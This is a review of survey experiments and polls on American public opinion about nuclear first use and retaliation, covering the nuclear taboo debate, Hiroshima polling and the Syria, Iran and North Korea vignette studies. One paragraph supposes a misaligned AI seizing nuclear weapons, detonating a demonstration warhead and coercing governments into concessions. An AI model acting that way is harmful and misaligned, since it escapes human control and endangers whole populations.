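# Public Opinion on Nuclear Use and Retaliation: What Survey Experiments Show

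## What the surveys ask and the terms they use

In survey experiments on nuclear use, researchers give people a short account of an imaginary war or crisis and ask whether their government should use nuclear weapons in it. Political scientists took up the method after *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) used it with Americans, and psychologists have since adopted it too. Researchers want to know when ordinary citizens would approve of a nuclear strike, how many civilian deaths they would accept from one, and how they would want their leaders to respond if an enemy used nuclear weapons first. Respondents have no experience to draw on, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

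### The puzzle of non-use

Hiroshima held its 81st anniversary ceremony on 6 August 2026 (Yamaguchi 2026, *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary*, Associated Press). Such a long period without nuclear use would have surprised the officials who planned around the bomb in the 1950s. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) collects some of their forecasts in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, thought tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, would inevitably come to count as conventional arms. Admiral Arthur Radford, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept their use as soon as people "could lay their hands upon them", according to minutes she quotes.

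Deterrence explains part of the gap, because a state that strikes a nuclear-armed enemy can expect a nuclear strike in return. But Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atomic responsiveness* that several nuclear powers have fought enemies without nuclear weapons and not used their own, even in major wars that they were losing. Something besides the fear of retaliation seems to have restrained them, and two explanations of that restraint have shaped most of the research.

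Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. She places it in people's beliefs about right and wrong, so non-use alone does not prove that it exists. Like older taboos, it concerns something dangerous, people expect dreadful consequences if anyone breaks it, and it draws a bright line, because using even a small nuclear weapon would cross it. It differs from them in that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons until they disarm, and those states openly prepare to use them. No treaty banned nuclear use outright when Tannenwald wrote. The later Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does, but the nuclear powers have not joined it.

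Tannenwald finds two old principles of war at the moral core of the taboo. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and they must not cause destruction out of proportion to their aims. The first principle underlies noncombatant immunity, the rule that nobody may deliberately attack civilians, and survey researchers often test the two ideas together. Tannenwald also argues that the taboo grew up partly against the wishes of the United States, which wanted to stay free to use its arsenal. Peace movements, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations pushed for the taboo. That history is her main evidence against the view that non-use merely serves the interests of the powerful.

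T. V. Paul, another political scientist, thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. In *Taboo or tradition* (2010), he argues that a taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states write strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances, and their leaders have considered it in many crises. He prefers the term "tradition". In his account, leaders learned how horrendous the effects of a nuclear attack are and saw that causing them would damage a state's reputation. They therefore deterred themselves, and each decision to hold back strengthened the habit. Those who reason this way often also worry that a state that uses the bomb once makes it easier for others to use it later, perhaps against that state or its allies. Paul thinks the tradition only partly explains non-use and can give way under enough material or political pressure. In 2010 he already thought that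 American, Russian, British and French policy was moving in that direction, since all four states had widened the conditions under which they might use the bomb.

The two accounts imply different responses when a nuclear strike becomes more useful. Someone who holds the taboo should refuse to weigh the advantages at all, but someone who fears only for the country's reputation, or fears setting a precedent, is already weighing advantages against disadvantages, and a large enough military gain might lead them to support a strike. Researchers can test this by varying how useful the imaginary strike is and seeing whether the answers change. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) describes much of the recent work as an attempt to test moral explanations against explanations from self-interest.

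There is disagreement about how much such a test can settle. A commentary in Lawfare, an online journal of law and security, judges the theory by Tannenwald's own description of a taboo as absolute and unthinking, and concludes from surveys in the United States, China, Britain, France and Israel that no taboo exists. Tannenwald could partly reply that she locates the taboo in the international community as a whole, allows that countries may have absorbed it to different degrees, and looks for evidence in treaties and diplomatic statements. But she also counts public opinion as evidence, so she cannot dismiss the surveys. If large numbers of citizens readily accept a nuclear strike, the taboo is weaker among the public than her description implies. Most of the surveys cannot show whether it still restrains the few people who could order a strike.

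One reason to survey the public is that Tannenwald's and Paul's theories both give public opinion a role. Smetana and colleagues note that Tannenwald found American leaders acutely aware of public opposition to the bomb, and that the damage to reputation Paul describes comes in part from the disapproval leaders expect. It is less clear whether officials today share the public's views or would heed them. Researchers call the difference between officials' and the public's survey answers the elite–public gap.

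### How a vignette experiment works

In a vignette experiment, respondents read one of two or more versions of a short story, called a vignette, whereas an ordinary opinion poll asks everyone the same question. The versions differ in a single detail, and a computer assigns each respondent to one at random. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the changed detail is the likely cause.

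In a hypothetical survey experiment, 300 people read that a hostile government has hidden missiles in a mountain tunnel and plans to fire them within days, and that the president can destroy the tunnel with a nuclear weapon. Half read that the strike would kill about 200 civilians in a nearby village, and the other half read that it would kill about 20,000 in a nearby town. All of them then say whether they would approve of the strike. If 75 of the 150 people in the first group approve (50 per cent) and 54 of the 150 in the second group do (36 per cent), the estimated effect of the higher death toll is a drop in approval of 14 percentage points.

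Each of these figures comes from a small group, and a different group would have given a slightly different figure. The margin of error measures this variation. It is usually calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who said yes and n is the size of the group. For 150 people split evenly, this gives 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/150), or about 0.08, so the range around the first group's 50 per cent is 42 to 58 per cent. If the researchers repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

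The difference between two groups is less certain than either group's figure, because both figures can be off. With 150 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. The invented drop of 14 points is larger than that, though the true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 25 points. A drop of 8 points would fall within the margin and be a hint of an effect at most. This problem is common in real studies. Smetana and colleagues found the same 16-point gap between two versions of a story among 406 British government employees and among 103 members of the British parliament. By the usual test, the gap was statistically significant in the larger sample and narrowly missed significance in the smaller one.

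The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled. It assumes a random sample, but many of these studies recruit volunteers through online panels. It also leaves out the story's effect on the answers. In the invented case, the 50 per cent depends on the hostile government, the few days' warning, the tunnel and the lack of any other way to destroy it, and a different story would change the figure. The 14-point difference is more reliable because both groups read the same story apart from the death toll. The experiments are therefore better at showing what changes opinion than at measuring how many people "support nuclear weapons".

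To tighten their design, Smetana and colleagues changed as little of the wording as they could between groups. One group read that 81 per cent of citizens would support a nuclear strike, and the other read the same text with "oppose" in place of "support". A third of their government employees read nothing about public opinion, as a baseline. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so that they could not choose a prediction to suit the results, and they checked whether the order of the stories mattered. Other teams run factorial experiments, which vary many details of the story at once and estimate the effect of each. These answer more questions with the same number of people, but each respondent has to weigh a denser story.

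### Questions that are easy to confuse

Two surveys that both report "support for nuclear weapons" can measure different things, depending largely on who used nuclear weapons first. First use means using nuclear weapons against an opponent that has not used them in the conflict, and it is what Tannenwald's taboo forbids. Retaliation is a military response to an attack, and it may be nuclear or conventional. The two can overlap. In one scenario by Smetana and colleagues, Iran kills at least 4,700 troops with missiles and nerve agents, and the text describes a possible American or British nuclear strike as "nuclear retaliation". The strike would be retaliation in the ordinary sense, but also first use, since Iran has not used a nuclear weapon. In another of their scenarios, North Korea fires two nuclear-armed missiles at a carrier group and the port of Busan, so a nuclear response would be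 second use. Tannenwald allows that the taboo may extend to nuclear retaliation, but the theory gives less reason to expect restraint after someone else has used nuclear weapons.

Preference and approval are also different measures. To measure preference, the researcher sets out options, such as a nuclear and a conventional strike, and the respondent picks one. To measure approval, the researcher says that the government has already chosen the nuclear strike and asks whether the respondent backs it. Some people will back a decision that they would not have made themselves. If 40 of 100 respondents pick the nuclear strike, and another 15 pick the conventional one but say that they would back the president either way, preference for the nuclear strike is 40 per cent and approval is 55 per cent. A headline could accurately use either figure. Approval is useful for predicting how much trouble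 a government would face after a strike, while preference is closer to what people want. Some studies measure neither. Smetana and colleagues had respondents play a national security adviser and rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to recommend nuclear weapons.

The size of the strike matters as much as its timing. A limited nuclear strike uses one or a few weapons and holds back most of the arsenal. Full retaliation is a large nuclear response, well beyond the scale of the attack that prompted it. A respondent who says yes to "nuclear retaliation" may have in mind a single warhead on a naval base or the destruction of a whole country, and researchers cannot tell which unless they spell out the choice. Surveys can also leave out options. In the North Korean scenario, respondents chose between nuclear and conventional strikes on key military sites, so they could not call for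 the destruction of North Korean cities or for accommodation, which means granting some or all of an attacker's demands to avoid further attacks.

These last distinctions matter most for a scenario that involves artificial intelligence. Some writers fear that a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could gain control of weapons, including nuclear ones. Without starting a general war, it could set off one warhead over open sea or empty land, a demonstrative strike that shows resolve and kills few people or none, and threaten more unless governments made concessions. Whether governments conceded would depend partly on their citizens. Frightened publics might press for accommodation, or they might become more determined and demand a military response, an effect known as provocation. No such attack has happened, and researchers designed the existing surveys around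 states and occasionally terrorist groups, so the evidence applies to the AI case only by analogy.

### The size of the literature

This literature is small enough for one person to read. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Nuclear taboo database* collects academic writing on why no one has used nuclear weapons in conflict since 1945, and sorts it into case studies, policy pieces, reviews and surveys. Using the December 2024 version, Smetana and colleagues count about ninety articles from the previous decade, more than 40 per cent of which relied mainly on surveys. That is roughly forty survey articles, not counting any published since. Scholars call this work the second wave of taboo research to distinguish it from earlier historical studies of leaders, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from Stanford's Center for International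 Security and Cooperation (CISAC).

The forty articles are not fully independent of one another. Sagan, Valentino or Smetana wrote or co-wrote nine of the twenty survey studies that Smetana and colleagues list as examples. Teams also reuse one another's scenarios. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, for instance, reworked one about Iran by Sagan and Valentino. This makes results easier to compare, but it can also carry over quirks in the original scenario. Kause et al. (2026), who mapped the research on public views of nuclear weapons, found renewed interest but not yet a coherent research community, and only some evidence that the field was moving beyond scattered, one-off studies.

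## Opinion polls on the atomic bombings and on nuclear use since 1945

Pollsters began asking Americans about the bomb within weeks of its first use, long before anyone ran an experiment on the subject. They have most often asked whether the United States was right to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved. In June 2025, 35 per cent called the bombings justified. Scholars have cited the decline as evidence that a nuclear taboo has taken hold among the public, but some of it probably comes from changes in the polls' wording, method and list of answers.

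### Approval of the bombings, 1945 to 2025

The 85 per cent comes from a Gallup poll that asked whether people approved of "using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities". Gallup (2005) dates the interviews to 10–15 August 1945, but a later Gallup article puts them about two weeks after the attacks. Either way, people answered as the war was ending or just after. The next poll in Gallup's published trend is from July 1990, when 53 per cent approved "looking back", so the trend does not show when opinion changed in those 45 years. Over the next fifteen years approval stayed between 53 and 59 per cent, and it was 57 per cent in July 2005.

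The widely quoted finding that 46 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings dates from 2015. Stanford News (2017) attributes it to a poll commissioned by Scott Sagan, the Stanford political scientist who co-wrote *Atomic Aversion*, in which that share still called the bombing "the right thing to do". YouGov's *A-bomb legacy* (2015) has the same figure for "the right decision", with 29 per cent choosing "the wrong decision". In a Pew telephone poll the same year, 56 per cent thought the bombings justified and 34 per cent did not, according to Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025). Most of the difference arises because a quarter of YouGov's respondents gave no verdict, compared with a tenth of Pew's. Among those who took a side, the two polls had almost the same split.

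The last column of the table shows the main readings with that adjustment. It also includes a YouGov (2016) poll that asked 2,097 adults about President Truman's decision.

| Date | Pollster | In favour (%) | Against (%) | Neither (%) | In favour, among those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 1945 | Gallup | 85 | 10 | 5 | 89 |
| Jul 1990 | Gallup | 53 | 41 | 6 | 56 |
| Jul 1995 | Gallup | 59 | 35 | 6 | 63 |
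| Jul 2005 | Gallup | 57 | 38 | 5 | 60 |
| 2015 | Pew Research Center | 56 | 34 | 10 | 62 |
| Jul 2015 | YouGov | 46 | 29 | 25 | 61 |
| May 2016 | YouGov | 45 | 25 | 30 | 64 |
| Jun 2025 | Pew Research Center | 35 | 31 | about 33 | 53 |

Approval of the bombings fell a long way between 1945 and 1990, then barely moved for a quarter of a century. Pew's 2025 survey of 5,044 adults is harder to interpret because it offered "not sure" as an answer, which the 2015 survey had not. Approval fell by 21 points between the two surveys, but disapproval also fell, from 34 to 31 per cent, so the people who stopped calling the bombings justified seem to have become unsure rather than opposed. Among those with a view, approval fell from 62 to 53 per cent, which suggests some real decline, provided that the new answer drew equally from both sides. A YouGov (2020) survey of 6,313 adults also found the country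 divided, with none of the three answers reaching 40 per cent.

Small changes in question wording can shift poll results as much as a decade can. In November 1991, Gallup found that 53 per cent approved of the bombings. In a Detroit Free Press survey the same year, cited in an earlier Pew Research Center review, 63 per cent said the attacks were a justified means of ending the war. The mention of ending the war may have raised support by reminding respondents of the bombings' purpose.

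Americans' views of the atomic bombings now differ more by age than they did in 2005. That year, Gallup found 56 per cent approval among adults under 30 and 61 per cent among the oldest group. In 2015 YouGov found that 45 per cent of under-30s were against the decision and 31 per cent were for it. In 2025 Pew found that 27 per cent of under-30s called the bombings justified, against 48 per cent of people aged 65 and over. If the young keep these views as they age, approval will continue to fall.

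### The demonstration option

Approve-or-disapprove questions leave out the option of exploding the first bomb over an uninhabited area as a warning, which American officials discussed in the summer of 1945. They rejected it partly because they feared that Japan would move American prisoners to the target and that a dud might stiffen Japanese resistance.

The pollster Elmo Roper put the idea to the public for *Fortune* magazine, which published the results on 30 November 1945. Jackson (1946), in *The Quarter's Polls*, printed the full question. It asked which of several statements came closest to the respondent's feelings about the use of the bomb:

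- 4.5 per cent said that the United States should not have used any atomic bombs.
- 13.8 per cent wanted the first bomb dropped on an unpopulated region, to show its power, and the second on a city only if Japan had still not surrendered.
- 53.5 per cent supported using both bombs on cities, as had happened.
- 22.7 per cent wished that the country had quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender.
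- 5.5 per cent did not know.

The second answer is milder than the third, but anyone who chose it still accepted an atomic attack on a city if the warning failed. On that reading, 90 per cent of Americans in 1945 accepted such an attack in at least some circumstances.

Other answers in the *Fortune* survey help explain the support for dropping more bombs. Some 56 per cent thought most Japanese people were naturally cruel and brutal if they had the chance, while 39 per cent thought so of Germans. More than half believed that, without the bomb, Japan would have held out for at least another six months.

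Researchers have since repeated the question twice. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks) reports the 2015 results, and *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Sagan and Sinclair, 2024) reports those from June 2024.

| Answer | 1945 (%) | 2015 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No atomic bombs at all | 4.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| Demonstration first, then a city if necessary | 13.8 | 31.6 | 20.9 |
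| Two bombs on cities, as happened | 53.5 | 28.5 | 19.4 |

Support for using many more bombs had fallen to 2.9 per cent by 2015. Support for the demonstration more than doubled between 1945 and 2015, then fell back as more people opposed any use of the bomb. That opposition rose by 22 points between 2015 and 2024, a suspiciously large change given that the share calling the bombings unjustified hardly moved in Pew's surveys. The questions differ, so both results could be right, but some of the jump might also come from differences in how the 2015 and 2024 surveys recruited people or handled uncertain answers.

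### Asking the same people again

Sagan and his co-author Gina Sinclair suspected that people could easily answer "no atomic bombs" when the question didn't mention what would follow. Their survey of 2,000 Americans on 21 June 2024 therefore followed up with respondents who had chosen the two more restrained answers.

Those who had opposed any use read that Japan had ignored a warning of "prompt and utter destruction" and refused to surrender unconditionally. When they chose again, 45.8 per cent wanted to end the war at once and let Japan keep its government. Another 19.2 per cent moved to the demonstration strike, and 10.5 per cent preferred to go on bombing Japanese cities with conventional weapons until Japan gave in. Sagan and Sinclair told those who had moved to the demonstration that it had also failed. Of these, 40.6 per cent now wanted to drop one atomic bomb and 16.2 per cent wanted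 to end the war. This group had only about 140 people, so the 40.6 per cent figure could be off by about eight points.

The people who had picked the demonstration in the original question also learned that Japan had not surrendered after it. Of these, 64.5 per cent then chose to bomb one city and a second only if necessary, almost 10 per cent chose to bomb two, and 8.1 per cent chose more conventional raids on cities. Sagan and Sinclair emphasize the total, 82 per cent, but it is less of a reversal than it sounds. Most of these people were keeping to their original answer, which already provided for bombing a city if the demonstration failed.

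Across all stages, 41.3 per cent of the sample were willing to use an atomic bomb on at least one city, and 51.25 per cent were willing to attack cities with atomic or conventional bombs. More than a quarter said they did not know. Sagan and Sinclair conclude that Americans hold no strong nuclear taboo and that noncombatant immunity does little to restrain them. They think the public may be "more of a goad than a constraint" on a president considering a nuclear strike.

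Sagan and Sinclair's first finding, that rejection of the bomb is shallow, is convincing. Only about 17 per cent of the full sample both rejected the bomb at the outset and chose to end the war after being told that Japan would not surrender. The totals are less certain. With 2,000 respondents the margin of error is about two points, so 51.25 per cent is indistinguishable from an even split. The follow-up questions also pushed respondents in only one direction. Sagan and Sinclair describe reminding respondents who had chosen restraint that Japan had not surrendered, but no matching reminder, such as the number of civilians killed, for those who had chosen two bombs. Some of those people might have changed their minds as well. The answers they report also do not include an invasion of Japan, the alternative that defenders of the bombing usually have in mind. Including it might have raised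 support for the bomb.

The follow-up also showed why some people rejected the bombing. Some of the group that wanted to end the war gave reasons close to those of the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argues that the United States needed only to defeat Japan, not to conquer it, and so should have reconsidered its demand for unconditional surrender. But by Sagan and Sinclair's count, about 16 per cent of respondents said that the country should keep out of foreign affairs. Someone who thinks America should have stayed neutral in the Second World War will oppose the bombing of Hiroshima whatever their view of nuclear weapons, yet in a simple poll their answer looks like evidence for the nuclear taboo.

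### Views of the bomb in general

Many Americans who approved of the bombings disliked the weapon. In October 1945 nearly 70 per cent said that atomic weapons should never be used again, according to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?*. In December 54 per cent told the National Opinion Research Center that the best way to prevent atomic war would be for the United Nations to become a kind of world government, with the power to stop every country, including the United States, from making the bomb. Jackson lists both that result and the *Fortune* figures, in which three-quarters of the public supported dropping two or more bombs on Japanese cities.

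Approval of the bomb's invention also fell after the war, while support for making more bombs grew. Gallup found in August 1945 that 69 per cent thought the development of the bomb a good thing. In a later Gallup poll reported by Time magazine, that figure had dropped to 55 per cent, while the share who wanted to go on making bombs had risen from 61 per cent in May 1946 to 70 per cent. By 1998 only 36 per cent called the invention a good thing. Someone could regret the bomb's invention, want a large stock of bombs and approve of their past use. None of these answers shows whether that person would support using the bomb in a new war.

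### Polls during the war with Iran

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,133 American adults how much they trusted Donald Trump to make the right decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. The poll ran from 19 to 23 February 2026, a few days before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. *Trust in Trump’s decision making on the use of military force overseas* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that 27 per cent trusted him a great deal or quite a bit, 13 per cent a moderate amount, and 59 per cent only a little or not at all, including 47 per cent who did not trust him at all. The margin of error was four points. Some 92 per cent of Democrats had little or no trust in him, compared with 65 per cent of independents and 20 per cent of Republicans.

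The war did not shift the figure. AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran have gone* (2026) again found 27 per cent with high trust in Trump on nuclear weapons in a poll of 19–23 March. Trust in his use of military force abroad was also 27 per cent, and trust in his handling of allies and adversaries was 26 per cent. Because the three results are so close, most respondents were probably giving their general opinion of the president. The result does not measure opposition to nuclear use, since a person may distrust Trump's judgement and still favour a nuclear strike in some emergency, or trust him because they expect him not to order one.

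Other wartime surveys asked about conventional escalation. In the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War*, 62 per cent opposed a ground invasion, and 55 per cent called it morally unacceptable to strike electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians. Among Republicans, 51 per cent thought such strikes acceptable. The Reagan National Defense Survey of 2,508 adults, conducted on 4–12 November, found that 55 per cent favoured expanding the air and naval campaign, 45 per cent favoured sending limited ground forces against nuclear facilities, and 34 per cent favoured a large ground war, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). None of these published accounts reports a question about using a nuclear weapon against Iran.

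### What respondents do not have to weigh

People who tell a pollster that bombing Hiroshima was wrong do not have to say what Truman should have done instead, or accept the deaths that the alternative would have caused. Two people can therefore give opposite answers because they imagine different alternatives, such as an invasion with enormous losses or a Japanese surrender that was about to happen anyway. Americans in 1945 had less need to imagine the alternative, since they had just lived through the war and most expected it would otherwise have gone on for months.

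However, forgetting the alternative does not explain all of the later disapproval. In Gallup's 2005 poll, 80 per cent said that the bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war, and 38 per cent disapproved of using them. At least 18 per cent of the sample must therefore have disapproved of the bombing even though they accepted the main argument for it. The poll did not test whether they would still disapprove if American soldiers' lives were at stake.

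Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked people about an imaginary war with Iran, and a majority prioritized protecting American troops even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians. Women's approval of the 1945 bombings was 31 points lower than men's in both Gallup's 2005 poll and Pew's 2025 poll. In the Iran experiment, however, women were at least as willing as men to support a nuclear strike, as Parker (2017) reports in *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*.

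## Experiments on using nuclear weapons first

People can condemn the bombing of Hiroshima in a poll without choosing an alternative. Three American survey experiments required participants to choose in hypothetical scenarios where the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons. The targets were an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria, a city in Iran, and North Korea. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino worked on all three studies, with Daryl Press on the first and Alida Haworth on the last. Much of the later debate about whether the public holds a nuclear taboo starts from these results.

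### A terrorist laboratory in Syria

*Atomic Aversion* used an internet survey in which respondents read about a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear weapon. The president could try to destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either strike would kill the same number of Syrian civilians. The nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success in every version of the story, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version.

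When the two weapons were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents chose the nuclear strike. The share rose to nearly two-fifths when the nuclear strike was 20 percentage points more likely to work, and to about half when it was 45 points more likely. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judges them largely by their military usefulness. This is evidence against the taboo as Tannenwald describes it, because people who held it would have refused the nuclear strike whatever its advantage.

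The same figures suggest that the aversion is more than slight. When both weapons had a 90 per cent chance of success and would kill equal numbers, about four in five respondents picked the conventional missiles, whereas people who saw no difference between the weapons should have split about evenly. Even when the nuclear strike had its greatest advantage, about half accepted a conventional strike that would probably fail, with an al-Qaeda bomb at stake, to avoid using a nuclear weapon. Most people in the study seem to have disliked nuclear use, but many of them would set that dislike aside for a good enough reason.

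Respondents who opposed a nuclear strike seem to have worried mainly that it would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This worry fits Paul's tradition of non-use better than Tannenwald's taboo. But a strike can set a dangerous precedent only if other governments now feel some restraint that it would weaken, so these respondents were in effect defending the custom of non-use, even if they did not regard it as sacred. Their stated reasons are also weaker evidence than their choices, because people who feel a vague horror of the bomb may give the most practical-sounding explanation.

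Press, Sagan and Valentino also found that more people approved of the nuclear strike than had chosen it. The two later studies found the same.

The equal death tolls make the experiment a good test of the nuclear taboo because, apart from the odds of success, the options differed mainly in the kind of weapon. They also make the results less applicable to a real crisis, in which a nuclear strike might kill far more people than a conventional one, spread fallout and alarm allies. In addition, few Americans would hesitate to attack the enemy in the scenario, and its laboratory was a military target, so respondents did not have to decide whether to kill civilians on purpose.

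### A ground war with Iran

In July 2015, Sagan and Valentino surveyed a representative sample of Americans through the polling company YouGov. They wanted to recreate Truman's choice in a present-day war, partly because they suspected that the polls on Hiroshima reflected how Americans now feel about Japan, a close ally.

The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) describes the fictional news article that respondents read. In it, the United States imposes severe sanctions on Iran for violating a nuclear agreement, and Iran responds by attacking an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people. This was the death toll at Pearl Harbor, though the news article does not mention the parallel. American air strikes destroy Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and air force, but Iran refuses to surrender unconditionally. The president orders an invasion,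 which stalls after a few months with 10,000 American soldiers dead.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, then give the president two options. The army can march on Tehran and lose another 20,000 American lives, or the United States can attack the city of Mashhad to shock Iran's government into surrender. The article made the purpose of the attack clear, describing it as "deliberately killing civilians". Sagan and Valentino varied the weapon and the number of deaths between groups.

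| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion (%) | Approved if the president ordered it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67 | higher than for either nuclear attack |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6 | just over 59 |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7 | just over 59 |

The smaller nuclear attack would kill five Iranian civilians for each American soldier it saved, and the larger one would kill a hundred. Close to half of respondents still preferred the larger attack to losing those soldiers.

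The design let Sagan and Valentino compare three accounts of how people make such a choice. If people hold a nuclear taboo, they would reject the nuclear attacks whatever they think of the conventional one. If they have absorbed the principle of noncombatant immunity, they would reject all three attacks. The third account is that people accept whatever helps the United States win with fewer American losses. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, describes this as roughly the reasoning ascribed to Truman.

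The last account fits the results best but does not fully explain them. Each attack spared the same 20,000 soldiers, so people who cared only about American losses should have supported all three equally. Instead, preference for attacking fell by about 19 points between the conventional attack and the larger nuclear one. About 11 of those points came from the change of weapon, with the death toll held at 100,000. This is the study's cleanest measure of aversion to nuclear weapons in particular, and it means that roughly one in six people who would have bombed Mashhad with conventional explosives refused to do it with a nuclear weapon. The other 8 points came from raising the death toll twentyfold.

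The evidence against public support for noncombatant immunity is stronger, because two-thirds of respondents preferred the conventional attack, which openly violated the principle without using nuclear weapons. Some may have assumed that a march on Tehran would also kill many Iranian civilians, which might explain why they did not see a choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. But the principle forbids deliberately attacking civilians even when it would reduce total deaths. Sagan called the public's support for the principle "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war", according to Parker.

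Hypothetical answers could understate or overstate real support for a nuclear strike. Sagan and Valentino consider the experiment a conservative test, because a thought experiment cannot recreate the urgency and emotion that Americans felt in 1945. A country that had just lost thousands of soldiers might be readier to kill. But in a real war, people would also see photographs of the dead and hear allied governments condemn the attack. The fictional Joint Chiefs laid out the options without dispute, whereas real generals, members of Congress and religious leaders would probably argue in public, and some would call the strike a crime.

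#### The offer of a deal

In August 1945 the United States signalled that Japan's emperor could keep his throne, and the emperor later said that he would have fought on without that assurance. Sagan and Valentino added a version of their experiment with a similar compromise, which Preble (2017) describes in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would lose all political power but remain a spiritual leader, with immunity from prosecution for war crimes. Respondents could accept this deal, continue the invasion, or launch the nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians.

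The deal attracted 41.1 per cent and the nuclear attack 40.3 per cent, nearly the same share. The other 19 per cent or so presumably chose to continue the invasion. Without the deal, 55.6 per cent preferred the attack and 44.4 per cent the invasion, so the offer of peace cut support for the attack by about 15 points and support for the invasion by about 26. Most people who had been ready to sacrifice soldiers in an invasion took the deal when it was available, but most supporters of the nuclear attack did not.

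Sagan and Valentino conclude that the value people placed on American and Iranian lives cannot by itself explain these choices, because the deal would have spared both. Preble attributes the choice of the bomb to a hunger for vengeance. Some respondents may instead have doubted that Iran would keep its word, thought that a leader who had killed thousands of Americans should not go free, or wanted a complete victory to deter other enemies. Still, the result shows that people who chose the nuclear attack were not only trying to save soldiers.

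#### Who supported the attack

Republicans, older people, supporters of the death penalty for murder and people who believed in retribution were more likely than others to favour using nuclear weapons against Iran. Most supporters of a nuclear attack also held ordinary Iranians partly responsible for the attack on the carrier, because Iranians had not overthrown their government. In the explanations Preble cites, one respondent claimed that Iranians had danced in the streets after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and another called the people to be killed "cockroaches".

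These are correlations within the sample, since the researchers did not assign anyone to believe in retribution. Someone who wants to use the bomb for other reasons may decide afterwards that the victims deserved it. Sagan himself says that blaming foreign civilians allows people to rationalize killing them, which suggests that people may support the strike before they find a reason for it.

Women supported the nuclear attack as readily as men did, although polls usually find women less supportive of war. Sagan suggests that women are more protective of their loved ones, so they oppose wars that put soldiers at risk but favour the bomb when the choice is between American soldiers and foreign civilians. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

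Other researchers have since reused the Iran story. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports psychological experiments, begun in 2019, that again found substantial support for using a nuclear weapon against Iranian civilians to end the war sooner.

### A preventive attack on North Korea

In the Iran scenario, Iran starts the war. Preble thought this detail mattered a great deal and doubted that Americans would be as enthusiastic about a strike on a country that had not attacked them. He also noted that a 2013 Gallup survey found that Iran was the least liked of a group of countries that included North Korea, with nine in ten Americans viewing it unfavourably. In 2017 he called for researchers to test other versions of the scenario.

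For *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?*, published in the magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019) used a YouGov survey of 3,000 Americans to study a conflict that worried people at the time. Donald Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in 2017, then announced in June 2018, after meeting its leader in Singapore, that it was no longer a nuclear threat.

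Respondents read that North Korea had tested a long-range missile capable of reaching the United States and that the American government was considering how to respond. One option was a preventive attack, which aims to stop an enemy from becoming more dangerous later, whereas a pre-emptive attack aims to stop an assault that is about to happen. Haworth and her colleagues varied whether the attack would use conventional or nuclear weapons, how many North Koreans it would kill (from 15,000 to 1.1 million), and how likely it was to prevent North Korea from hitting back.

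Haworth and her colleagues found that most respondents did not want a preventive attack of any kind on North Korea, but just over a third did. When the attack was a nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 North Koreans, 33 per cent preferred it. Support among many of these people did not fall significantly when the expected death toll was a million or more. The researchers described the results as both reassuring and disturbing.

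About a third of respondents supported a preventive attack on North Korea, whether it was conventional or nuclear. A nuclear taboo should make people much less willing to support the nuclear attack, so the low support for it, though reassuring, is little evidence of a taboo. Most of the opposition seems to have been to starting a war with North Korea, with any weapon. Someone who rejects a nuclear strike for that reason might still accept one in a war that North Korea began.

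The insensitivity to the number of deaths is harder to interpret. The increase from 15,000 to 1.1 million is more than seventyfold, and anyone who put real weight on North Korean lives would be expected to react to it. Supporters may have put almost no weight on those lives, or they may have been thinking of a North Korean missile hitting an American city and judged even a million North Korean deaths the lesser evil. A third of the public would have accepted killing on that scale to remove a threat that had not yet materialised.

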